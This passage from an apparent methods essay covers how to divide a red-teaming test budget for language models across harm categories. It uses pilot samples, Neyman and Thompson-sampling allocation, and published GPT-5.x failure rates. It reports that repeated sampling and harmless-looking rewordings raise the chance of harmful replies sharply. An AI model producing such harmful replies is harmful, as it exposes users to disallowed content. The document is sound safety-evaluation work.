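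Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget. In 223 settings, they chose between a cheap model and a better one costing 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, to find the single most effective attack. Using the forecasts, they picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could similarly forecast each category's worst prompt and move tests to the categories where the danger grows fastest, though Jones and colleagues did not try this.

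The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt to the model. If the developer applied it to a log, it would forecast what a much larger number of ordinary users might encounter. To forecast attacks, the developer needs a sample of attack prompts, which is another reason to reserve some tests for categories that look safe in the log.

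Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure small probabilities. It uses the same reweighting as Pinterest's sampling of high-risk posts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to replies, using a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply.

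Testing each request only once can also miss harmful replies that repeated sampling would find. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

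The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers do not. Its estimates also reflect the grader's mistakes and cover only prompts the tester already has. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another, so the developer still has to use part of each minimum budget to find new prompts.

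## Testing a small fresh sample first and updating the allocation

Before dividing the whole budget, a developer can run a few adversarial tests in every category. The results will be noisy, because 20 tests give little information about a rare failure, but the noise shrinks as the developer runs more. The tests come from the red-team population, so they don't have the log's selection bias.

### Noise against bias

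The table compares three plans for two equally weighted categories. In the last column, the developer runs 20 fresh tests in each category, applies Jeffreys smoothing to the counts and puts the results into the Neyman formula. The entries show how far, on average, the variance of the main tests exceeds the smallest achievable variance.

| Failure rates under attack | Failure rates in the log | Even split | Plan from the log | Plan from 20 fresh tests each |
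|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 1.2% and 0.2% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% and 1% | 2% and 0.1% | 36% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 20% and 1% | 0.1% and 2% | 36% | 253% | 7% |

The first row is the earlier example in which attackers succeed equally often at harassment and fraud, but ordinary users do not. Here 40 fresh tests give a much better plan than a log of any size. In the second row, the log understates both rates tenfold, but this shared error cancels, so the log gives the better plan. In the third row, the log has the categories in the wrong order, and following it gives a very bad plan.

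When the true rates are 20% and 1%, the log gives a better plan than the fresh tests if its rate for the 20% group is roughly 5 to 55 times its rate for the 1% group. A developer with good reason to expect that much accuracy could skip the first round. Otherwise, the fresh tests are safer because their error has a known size.

This advantage depends on the first round using the same attack types, grader and filters as the main tests. Twenty hastily written prompts would have their own selection bias.

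### How large the first round should be

Yamin recommends a balanced pilot of about n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n. That is 72 out of 600, 100 out of 1,000 or 466 out of 10,000.

The rule balances two costs. The planner has to divide the m pilot observations equally, before learning anything, so the variance lost in this way grows with m and is proportional to m/n² in the worst case. A larger pilot improves the division of the remaining observations, but the worst-case loss there falls only as 1/√m, which contributes about 1/(n√m). Ignoring constants, the two costs are equal when

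m/n² = 1/(n√m), so m^(3/2) = n and m = n^(2/3).

With this rule, the worst-case loss falls as n^(−4/3). With a pilot of fixed size or a fixed share of the budget, it falls only as 1/n, because a fixed-size pilot provides no more information as the budget grows and a fixed-share pilot uses too much of the budget to gather it.

Yamin derived the rule for experiments with one treated and one untreated group, so a pilot of 100 observations means 50 in each. Splitting 100 tests across five harm categories would leave only 20 for each, and matching Yamin's 50 would take 250 tests. The theorem describes how the pilot should grow with the budget, but it doesn't establish that 100 is the best pilot size for a budget of 1,000 tests.

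For the five categories with failure rates from 20% to 1%, the pilot size matters little, because a larger pilot improves the allocation but leaves fewer tests to allocate. Suppose the developer uses smoothed pilot results to allocate the remaining tests, then combines the two rounds in proportion to their sizes. With either 20 or 50 pilot tests per category, the variance of the estimated overall failure rate is on average about 10% lower than with an equal split of all 1,000 tests.

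No pilot is guaranteed to help. Yamin proves that any plan that ever uses pilot results to change the allocation does worse than an equal split in some cases where the groups are equally variable, because the planner is then reacting to noise.

### Whether the first results count in the final estimate

The developer can include pilot results in the published failure rates, but shouldn't simply add them to the later results. Suppose the developer runs 20 fraud tests first, then 40 more if none fails or 100 more if any fails. At a true failure rate of 1%, the share of failures among all the fraud tests averages 0.86%. This average is too low because the 100 tests that follow a high first result dilute it more than the 40 tests that follow a low one.

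To avoid the bias, Yamin estimates the rate separately in each round and averages the two estimates with weights fixed in advance. If 100 of 1,000 tests are in the pilot, the weights could be 10% and 90%. Each round's estimate is correct on average, so the weighted average is too. Discarding the pilot would also avoid the bias, but in the five-category example the variance would then be only about 1% lower than with an equal split.

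*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses another correction, for a fixed list of items. The correction counts the pilot results as they are and uses the second round to estimate failures among only the remaining items. Suppose a list has 2,000 fraud prompts, one of 20 pilot prompts fails, and one of 60 later prompts fails. The estimated number of failures is 1 + 1,980/60 = 34, a rate of 1.7%. Simply pooling the two samples would give 2/80, or 2.5%. On a list this long, the pilot has only 1% of the weight, so the correction wastes most of the pilot's information.

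Attackers may also improve between rounds. If the red team finds a strong jailbreak during the pilot and uses it from then on, the two rounds measure different populations. The developer should then use the pilot only for planning.

### Updating after every test

A developer can also keep revising the allocation as results arrive. *TS-Neyman* adapts Thompson sampling, which bases each choice on a randomly drawn guess consistent with the data so far.

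1. Run at least two tests in every category.
2. For each category, draw a plausible variance σ̃_k² = [ν₀s₀² + (n_k − 1)s_k²]/X. Here s_k² is the variance observed in n_k tests, s₀² is a starting guess, and ν₀ is roughly the number of tests the guess counts for. X is a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_k − 1 degrees of freedom.
3. Compute how much one more test would reduce the variance of the overall rate if the drawn value were true: w_k²σ̃_k²/[n_k(n_k + 1)].
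4. Run the next test in the category with the largest reduction, update that category's results, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

When a category has had few tests, X varies widely relative to its average, and so does the drawn variance. The category therefore sometimes gets another test even when its results so far suggest a low variance. Suppose harassment has had 100 tests and its drawn variance is 0.16, while fraud has had 20 tests without a failure. With equal weights, fraud gets the next test if its drawn variance exceeds 0.16 × 420/10,100 = 0.0067, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.7%. A greedy plug-in rule, which always acts on the current estimate, would estimate fraud's variance as zero and never test fraud again.

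The paper proves that the share of tests given to each group approaches the Neyman allocation as the budget grows. It also replays the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, using results that record whether a text classifier mislabelled each comment. It sorts the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence. The error rate ranges from 2.1% in the most confident group to 31.2% in the least confident.

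With budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels, the method's mean squared error was at most about 8% higher than the oracle allocation's and 7% to 14% lower than an equal split's. At the smallest budget, it was 10% lower than the oracle's, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

The plug-in rules did far worse. With 2,000 labels, a two-stage version had 16 times the oracle's squared error, and the greedy version had 34 times. The greedy version assigned an average of 1,506 labels to the least confident group, compared with 703 for the oracle and 695 for the new method. The plug-in rules' losses relative to the oracle's grew with the budget because they kept adding labels to some groups while others had almost none.

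The classifier's errors are much more common than many harmful outputs, so the replay doesn't show how the method would handle a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The method also needs each result before it can choose the next test. An automated attack with an automated grader can work that way, but specialists who spend days on a campaign cannot. The paper advises combining the method with minimum quotas.

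### Pausing once instead

A single update to the allocation may be enough. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, studied how to divide repeated attempts among benchmark questions when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. They treat each question as its own category, give every question the same number of attempts, and then make a single update, allocating the remaining attempts by estimated variance.

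The method estimates those variances by fitting one statistical model to all the questions. If a question's few pilot answers are all wrong, it uses results from the other questions to estimate how much that question's answers might still vary. Each question gets at least one fresh attempt after the pause, and the weights for the two rounds are fixed in advance.

Shen and colleagues tested this on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. The method reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with a budget of 8 attempts per question and by 33.6% with 64, compared with giving every question the same number of attempts. A plug-in rule reduced it by only 6% to 9%, even though they chose its pilot size with hindsight. The pilot used half the attempts at the smallest budget and about a quarter at the largest. An adapted version of the one-test-at-a-time method did slightly worse at every budget.

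For a red team that works in batches, these results favour pausing once, at a planned point, to update the allocation. But the benchmarks had 19 to 100 questions, and five harm categories offer much less of a pattern to learn. The method did worse than equal allocation in one combination, by up to 2.4%, and 96 of the 100 questions there had success rates below 20% or above 80%. Red-team categories often have rates that extreme.

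### Variance signals from another model

Another model's answers can replace some of the early tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* has a smaller surrogate model answer every question ten times. It groups each question's answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, which is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. Questions with zero entropy form one group, and the others form four groups of equal size.

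For each group, the method then averages the share of answers that agree with the most common one. It uses that average as p in √(p(1 − p)) to estimate the standard deviation, adds the fixed allowance described earlier, and divides the labels among the groups based on the results.

With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision. For example, on a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 Nano's answers helped estimate GPT-5.4's accuracy with 22 labels instead of 30. Part of the gain comes from the grouping, so a red team that keeps its harm categories fixed should expect a smaller gain.

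Unlike with a log, the developer can give a surrogate the red team's own prompts. This removes the selection bias but introduces error from the differences between the two models. If the smaller surrogate refuses a disguised fraud request ten times out of ten, its entropy is zero, but the larger model may understand the disguise and comply. Entropy is also zero if the surrogate gives the same harmful answer every time.

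The experiments covered only questions whose answers a program could convert to a standard form, and harmful replies are harder to compare. Red-teamers would probably do better to run the previous model on the new attack prompts and grade its replies for harm. This takes little effort if both the attacks and the grading are automated.

### When fresh results should overrule the log

The log can still provide a starting guess if the developer limits its weight. Suppose the log gives an estimated fraud failure rate of 1% after scaling for the bias that all categories share. If all 10,000 logged fraud prompts counted in full, five failures in 20 fresh tests would raise the estimate only to 1.05%.

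The weight given to the guess from the log should instead depend on D, the assumed limit on the bias that differs between categories. If the developer is about 95% sure of that limit, the guess should count as roughly (2/ln D)² failures, which is eight for D = 2 and two for D = 4. With D = 4, the guess for fraud becomes two failures in 200 tests, and five failures in 20 fresh tests raise the estimate from 1% to 3.2%.

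The one-test-at-a-time method could use the log in the same way, through its starting guess s₀². In a sensitivity test, *TS-Neyman* varied this guess over a sixteenfold range and gave it the weight of between half a test and five tests. The squared error stayed between 0.94 and 1.04 times the oracle's, so a bad guess did little harm at such low weights.

None of these papers covers when to abandon a log. Shen and colleagues cite a related design by Sukhatme and Tang (1975), who used a preliminary sample to choose between proportional and Neyman allocation. A red team could make a similar choice after its first round by checking whether the results are compatible with the log and the assumed D.

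The GPT-5.4 figures show how such a check might work. Disallowed sexual content was eight times as common in traffic as violent content. With D = 2, the failure rate for sexual content under attack should still be at least twice the rate for violence, so with equal numbers of tests, at most a third of the failures should be violent. On OpenAI's harder prompts, 50 tests in each category would typically produce about eight violent failures and three sexual ones. If the bound were correct, eight or more of 11 failures would be violent less than 1% of the time.

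The developer should then stop using the log for these categories. Planning from the fresh counts alone would give violence 60% of the remaining tests, which is the best share at those rates. With only 20 tests in each category, the likely result would be three failures for violence and one for sexual content. A result at least that lopsided would occur 11% of the time even if the bound were correct, so the check would be inconclusive.

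If a check fails and the fresh sample contains too few failures to plan from, the developer should return to the default allocation for the remaining tests, keeping any minimum budgets for severe harms. Some discrepancies justify this without a calculation. One is a successful attack of a kind missing from the log, which means that no finite ratio bound was valid. Returning to the default is also justified if the log's grader and the red team's grader disagree about the same replies much more often in one category than in another, or if the company has added a filter to only some categories since collecting the log.

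Higher failure rates in every category don't justify abandoning the log, because a shared increase mostly cancels out of the allocation. Finding no fresh failures in a category where failures are rare doesn't justify it either, since 20 tests will usually find none.

The choice of default matters when the weights are unequal. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with an equal split, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the oracle allocation. The equal split did worse because it spent too many checks on small groups. With the traffic weights used earlier for the five harm categories, an equal split has a variance 88% above the minimum, compared with 10% for proportional allocation. A developer using those weights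 should therefore make proportional allocation the default.

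## A worked example with nine harm categories

Williams and colleagues published failure rates for nine categories of disallowed content, both in ordinary ChatGPT traffic and on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts". These figures are detailed enough to try the method on a real model. Someone planning tests of GPT-5.4 could have used GPT-5.2's traffic as the log, and GPT-5.4's failure rates on the Challenging Prompts show how good the plan would have been. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have divided a test budget this way, and every allocation, variance and odds ratio below is a new calculation from the published rates.

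The Challenging Prompts are only a stand-in for attacks, because OpenAI selected them for having caused failures before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also describes jailbreak tests in which the attacker adapts during the conversation. Those would be a better stand-in, but the card gives only an overall result, without a breakdown by category.

The traffic rates count replies on all subjects, so they also reflect how popular each subject is.

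| Category | GPT-5.2 failures per 100,000 replies in traffic | GPT-5.2 failures on Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4 failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Violence | 11.4 | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Hate | 17.8 | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
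| Self-harm | 5.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

"Violence" here means graphic depictions of injury, while "violent wrongdoing" means help with violent crime.

The log is large enough that sampling error is not the main problem. Williams and colleagues analysed about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If each contributed one reply, there were roughly 177 failures for sexual content, 23 for violence and 10 for self-harm. Twenty-three failures are enough to estimate the standard deviation for violence to within about 10%. Only the estimate for extremism, which has one or two failures, is very uncertain.

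### Violence and sexual content

In the log, the traffic rates are 11.4 for violence and 88.7 for sexual content. Splitting the tests in proportion to the square roots of these rates, 3.4 and 9.4, puts 26% on violence and 74% on sexual content. On the Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4's standard deviations were 0.375 for violence and 0.250 for sexual content, so the best split was 60% violence and 40% sexual content.

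When tests are split according to the log, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is 58% above the minimum. When they are split evenly, it is 4% above. A developer who ran 1,000 tests split according to the log would estimate the rate about as precisely as with 660 tests split evenly.

Noise in the test results can't explain this, because the log's split would match an even split only if GPT-5.4's failure rate on violence prompts were about 2.3%. The model failed 11 of what were probably 65 such prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 28% for that rate.

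Rosenman and Owen's rule would have avoided most of the damage. It departs from an even split only if the bounds on the two categories do not overlap, which here requires

88.7/R > 11.4 × R, or R < 2.8.

A developer who set the ratio bound R at 2.8 or more would have kept the even split. Setting R at 2 would have given sexual content 58% of the tests and made the variance 9% higher than with an even split.

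### All nine categories

If all nine categories have equal weight and the budget is 1,000 tests, the plan based on the log assigns 242 tests to sexual content, 192 to harassment, 128 to violent wrongdoing, 108 to hate, 93 to non-violent wrongdoing, 87 to violence, 69 to sexual content involving minors, 57 to self-harm and 23 to extremism. An equal split would assign 111 to each category.

This time the log's plan has a variance 7% below the equal split's, because it assigns 88 fewer tests to extremism. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the extremism prompts, so at face value every test there was wasted. If the developer leaves extremism out and divides the tests among the other eight categories, the log's plan is 2% worse than an equal split. If the developer also leaves out non-violent wrongdoing, the other category with no failures, the log's plan is 6% worse.

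The true rates for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing may not be zero. In the GPT-5.6 card, the extremism scores are all consistent with a set of 53 prompts, and the non-violent wrongdoing scores with a set of about 300. If GPT-5.4 was tested on sets of those sizes, the 95% upper limits are 5.5% for extremism and 1% for non-violent wrongdoing. Jeffreys smoothing would put the rates at 0.9% and 0.2%. At those smoothed rates, the plan based on the log has no advantage over an equal split, even with all nine categories included.

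The next model's results showed that the zeros were misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5% of the extremism prompts, after three earlier models had failed on none. At that rate, 23 tests would have had a 17% chance of finding no failures.

The seven categories with observed failures therefore give a fairer comparison. Each plan below divides the same number of tests among those seven.

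| Plan | Variance compared with an equal split |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's traffic, used as if it were the truth | 6% higher |
| Halfway between the traffic plan and an equal split | 2% lower |
| Rosenman and Owen's rule, with D = 2 | 4% lower |
| GPT-5.2's failure rates on the Challenging Prompts | 7% lower |
| Best possible plan, known only afterwards | 14% lower |

Even a perfect plan would have gained only 14%, because the standard deviations among these seven differ by less than a factor of four. Cai and Rafi warn against plug-in allocation in cases like this.

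Most of the log-based plan's loss comes from violence, which gets 98 of every 1,000 tests but would get 217 under the best plan. Averaging the log-based plan with the equal split raises violence to 120 and still gives harassment more than an equal share, which is enough to turn a small loss into a small gain. Rosenman and Owen's rule leaves violence at its default share. It adds tests for sexual content and harassment, taking them from self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The rule used a D of 2, which was much too low, so its gain was partly luck.

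The 6% loss is far less certain than the result for the two categories alone. If GPT-5.4's true failure rate for violence were below 8.6%, just outside the 95% interval, the log's plan would have beaten an equal split. Without violence, the log's plan is 5% better than an equal split, and without harassment it is 15% worse. It would be 10% worse if all nine categories were kept but violent wrongdoing, self-harm and sexual content involving minors were each given three times the weight of the others.

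GPT-5.2's test results made a better pilot because they measure how often a model failed on this kind of prompt, and a subject's popularity with users does not affect them. However, the comparison probably overstates the advantage of these earlier results, because OpenAI seems to have reused many of the same prompts for both models. A red team that writes new attacks for each release could expect a smaller gain.

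The earlier results were also unstable. When OpenAI republished GPT-5.2's scores seven weeks later, the failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing had fallen from 7.7% to 0.7%, while the rate for hate had risen from 2.1% to 7.3% and the rate for sexual content involving minors from 0.9% to 5.2%. OpenAI says it scores the latest version of each older model and the evaluations vary somewhat. A plan based on the revised rates would have beaten an equal split by 12% instead of 7%. GPT-5.4's scores did not change between the two cards.

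### How much of the bias the categories share

To see how much of the log's bias is shared, and so mostly cancels out of the allocation, divide each category's odds of failure on the Challenging Prompts by its odds in the log. For violence, this is

(0.169/0.831) / (0.000114/0.999886) ≈ 1,784.

The last column compares each result with a shared factor of 380, which makes the largest departure as small as possible.

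| Category | Odds on the tests divided by odds in the log | Departure from 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,784 | 4.7 times higher |
| Sexual content involving minors | 489 | 1.3 times higher |
| Harassment | 474 | 1.2 times higher |
| Hate | 340 | 1.1 times lower |
| Self-harm | 263 | 1.4 times lower |
| Violent wrongdoing | 120 | 3.2 times lower |
| Sexual content | 81 | 4.7 times lower |

A developer who bounded each category separately would have needed an R of nearly 1,800, which would make the log useless. With the shared factor removed, a D of 4.7 covers all seven categories, and four of them are within a factor of 1.5 of the shared value.

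But a D of 4.7 is still too large for the log to be useful. The bounds for all seven categories overlap, and Rosenman and Owen's rule splits the tests equally. The developer could have roughly predicted this, because the same calculation with GPT-5.1's traffic and GPT-5.2's test results gives a D of 4.0, at which the rule moves only a few tests per 1,000 away from equal shares.

The factor is harder to estimate for the two categories with no observed failures. If non-violent wrongdoing had about 300 prompts, its factor was probably below 76, which would make it lower than the factor for any of the other seven categories. For extremism, the factor could be anything from zero to about 7,000.

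These factors reflect both how difficult the Challenging Prompts are and how often users raise each subject. A developer with access to the log could separate the two. The factor for violence is 22 times the factor for sexual content. If ChatGPT's users asked for sexual content 22 times as often as for graphic violence, that would account for the whole difference, and failure rates per relevant prompt would have led to nearly the right split. OpenAI has not published how often users raise each subject, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the log's poor performance came from dividing failures by all prompts instead of only the relevant ones.

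### The same comparison for other releases

One release could be unusual, but the published figures allow three more comparisons of the same kind. In each, one model's traffic serves as the log for testing the next model. The table compares the variance with that of an equal split, leaving out any category in which the new model had no observed failures.

| Log and model tested | Categories | Traffic plan | Halfway to equal | Rosenman and Owen's rule, D = 2 | Previous model's test results |
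|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | 8 | +25% | +5% | +6% | +4% |
| GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2 | 8 | +5% | −3% | −4% | −8% |
| GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | 7 | +6% | −2% | −4% | −7% |
| GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 | 9 | +14% | −1% | +3% | 0% |

The traffic plan did worse than an equal split every time. It did worst with GPT-5.1, where it gave 167 of every 1,000 tests to violent wrongdoing and only 44 to sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of the prompts about violent wrongdoing and 8.7% of those about sexual content involving minors.

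Some of the traffic plan's losses depend on leaving out extremism. If the developer includes it and treats its true failure rate as zero, the loss for GPT-5.1 shrinks from 25% to 12%, and the 5% loss for GPT-5.2 becomes a 3% gain. This choice doesn't affect the last row, because GPT-5.5 had failures in every category. The hate score in that row is doubtful because OpenAI found that it came from requests to translate offensive text, and that translating such text does not break its rules. If GPT-5.5 had no real hate failures, the traffic plan's loss would be 22%.

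Earlier test results were a better guide than traffic, but still unreliable. They failed for GPT-5.1 because GPT-5 had given unsafe replies to only 0.9% of the prompts about minors, so the plan gave that category 47 of every 1,000 tests, and its failure rate then rose almost tenfold. For GPT-5.5, the Neyman formula without smoothing would have assigned no tests to extremism, because GPT-5.4 had no failures in that category. With smoothing, assuming sets of 53 and 300 prompts for the two categories with zero failures, the plan performed the same as an equal split.

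These four comparisons provide much less evidence than four independent ones would, because they involve the same company, the same categories and many of the same prompts. Changes in measurement may also account for some of the differences. For example, OpenAI first reported a failure rate of 2.1% for GPT-5.5 on violent wrongdoing and later reported 6.0%, and it warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

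### Adding minimums to a plan for 1,000 tests

Extremism shows why each category needs a minimum number of tests. Sixty tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the true rate is 5%, and a 99% chance at GPT-5.5's rate of 7.5%. Reserving 60 for each of the nine categories takes 540 tests and leaves 460 to distribute among them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a similar safeguard when it divides labels among groups. Its algorithm replaces any very small variance estimate with a fixed constant and then guarantees every group a minimum number of labels. The minimum matters most for a plan based on earlier tests, because GPT-5.2's extremism score would otherwise leave that category with no tests.

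Every plan for testing GPT-5.4 in the next table assigns at least 60 tests to each category. The equal split leaves one test unassigned. The first variance row uses the smoothed rates of 0.9% for extremism and 0.2% for non-violent wrongdoing. The last row changes only the extremism rate, to 7.5%.

| | Equal split | Traffic plan | Halfway to equal | Rosenman and Owen's rule, D = 2 | GPT-5.2's test results | Best plan for GPT-5.4's observed rates |
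|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 111 | 184 | 152 | 142 | 211 | 207 |
| Violence | 111 | 83 | 99 | 108 | 154 | 191 |
| Sexual content | 111 | 231 | 176 | 179 | 104 | 127 |
| Hate | 111 | 104 | 110 | 108 | 77 | 118 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 111 | 66 | 90 | 102 | 60 | 92 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 111 | 123 | 120 | 108 | 77 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 111 | 60 | 84 | 85 | 114 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 111 | 89 | 102 | 108 | 143 | 60 |
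| Extremism | 111 | 60 | 67 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Change in variance | | −2% | −7% | −8% | −8% | −22% |
| Change in variance if extremism fails 7.5% of the time | | +8% | +1% | +2% | +2% | −11% |

With the smoothed rates, all the plans beat an equal split, mainly because they allocate fewer tests to extremism. But if the failure rate for extremism is the same as it was with GPT-5.5, the four plans that a developer could have made all do worse than an equal split, some slightly and some clearly. Whether the log helped therefore depends on a single category, whose score is based on perhaps 53 prompts.

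The choice of plan has little effect on the precision of the overall failure rate in either case. With the smoothed rates, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points under an equal split, 0.74 under the traffic plan, 0.72 under the plan based on GPT-5.2's test results and 0.66 under the best plan. The choice matters more for estimates of a single category. For violence, the standard error is 3.6 points under an equal split, 4.1 under the traffic plan and 2.7 under the best plan.

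An equal split would have been the sensible choice for a developer who had only GPT-5.2's traffic. The halfway plan did a little better in three of the four releases, but the developer could not have known from the log to stop halfway. A developer who also had GPT-5.2's test results could reasonably have based the allocation on those instead, with the minimums.

A company might get a better plan from its log if it counted only the relevant prompts in each category, and a worse one if its attackers behave less like its users. OpenAI could answer much of this question by publishing the number of logged prompts and the jailbreak success rate for each category. The same figures from another company would show whether violence and sexual content change places in its data too.
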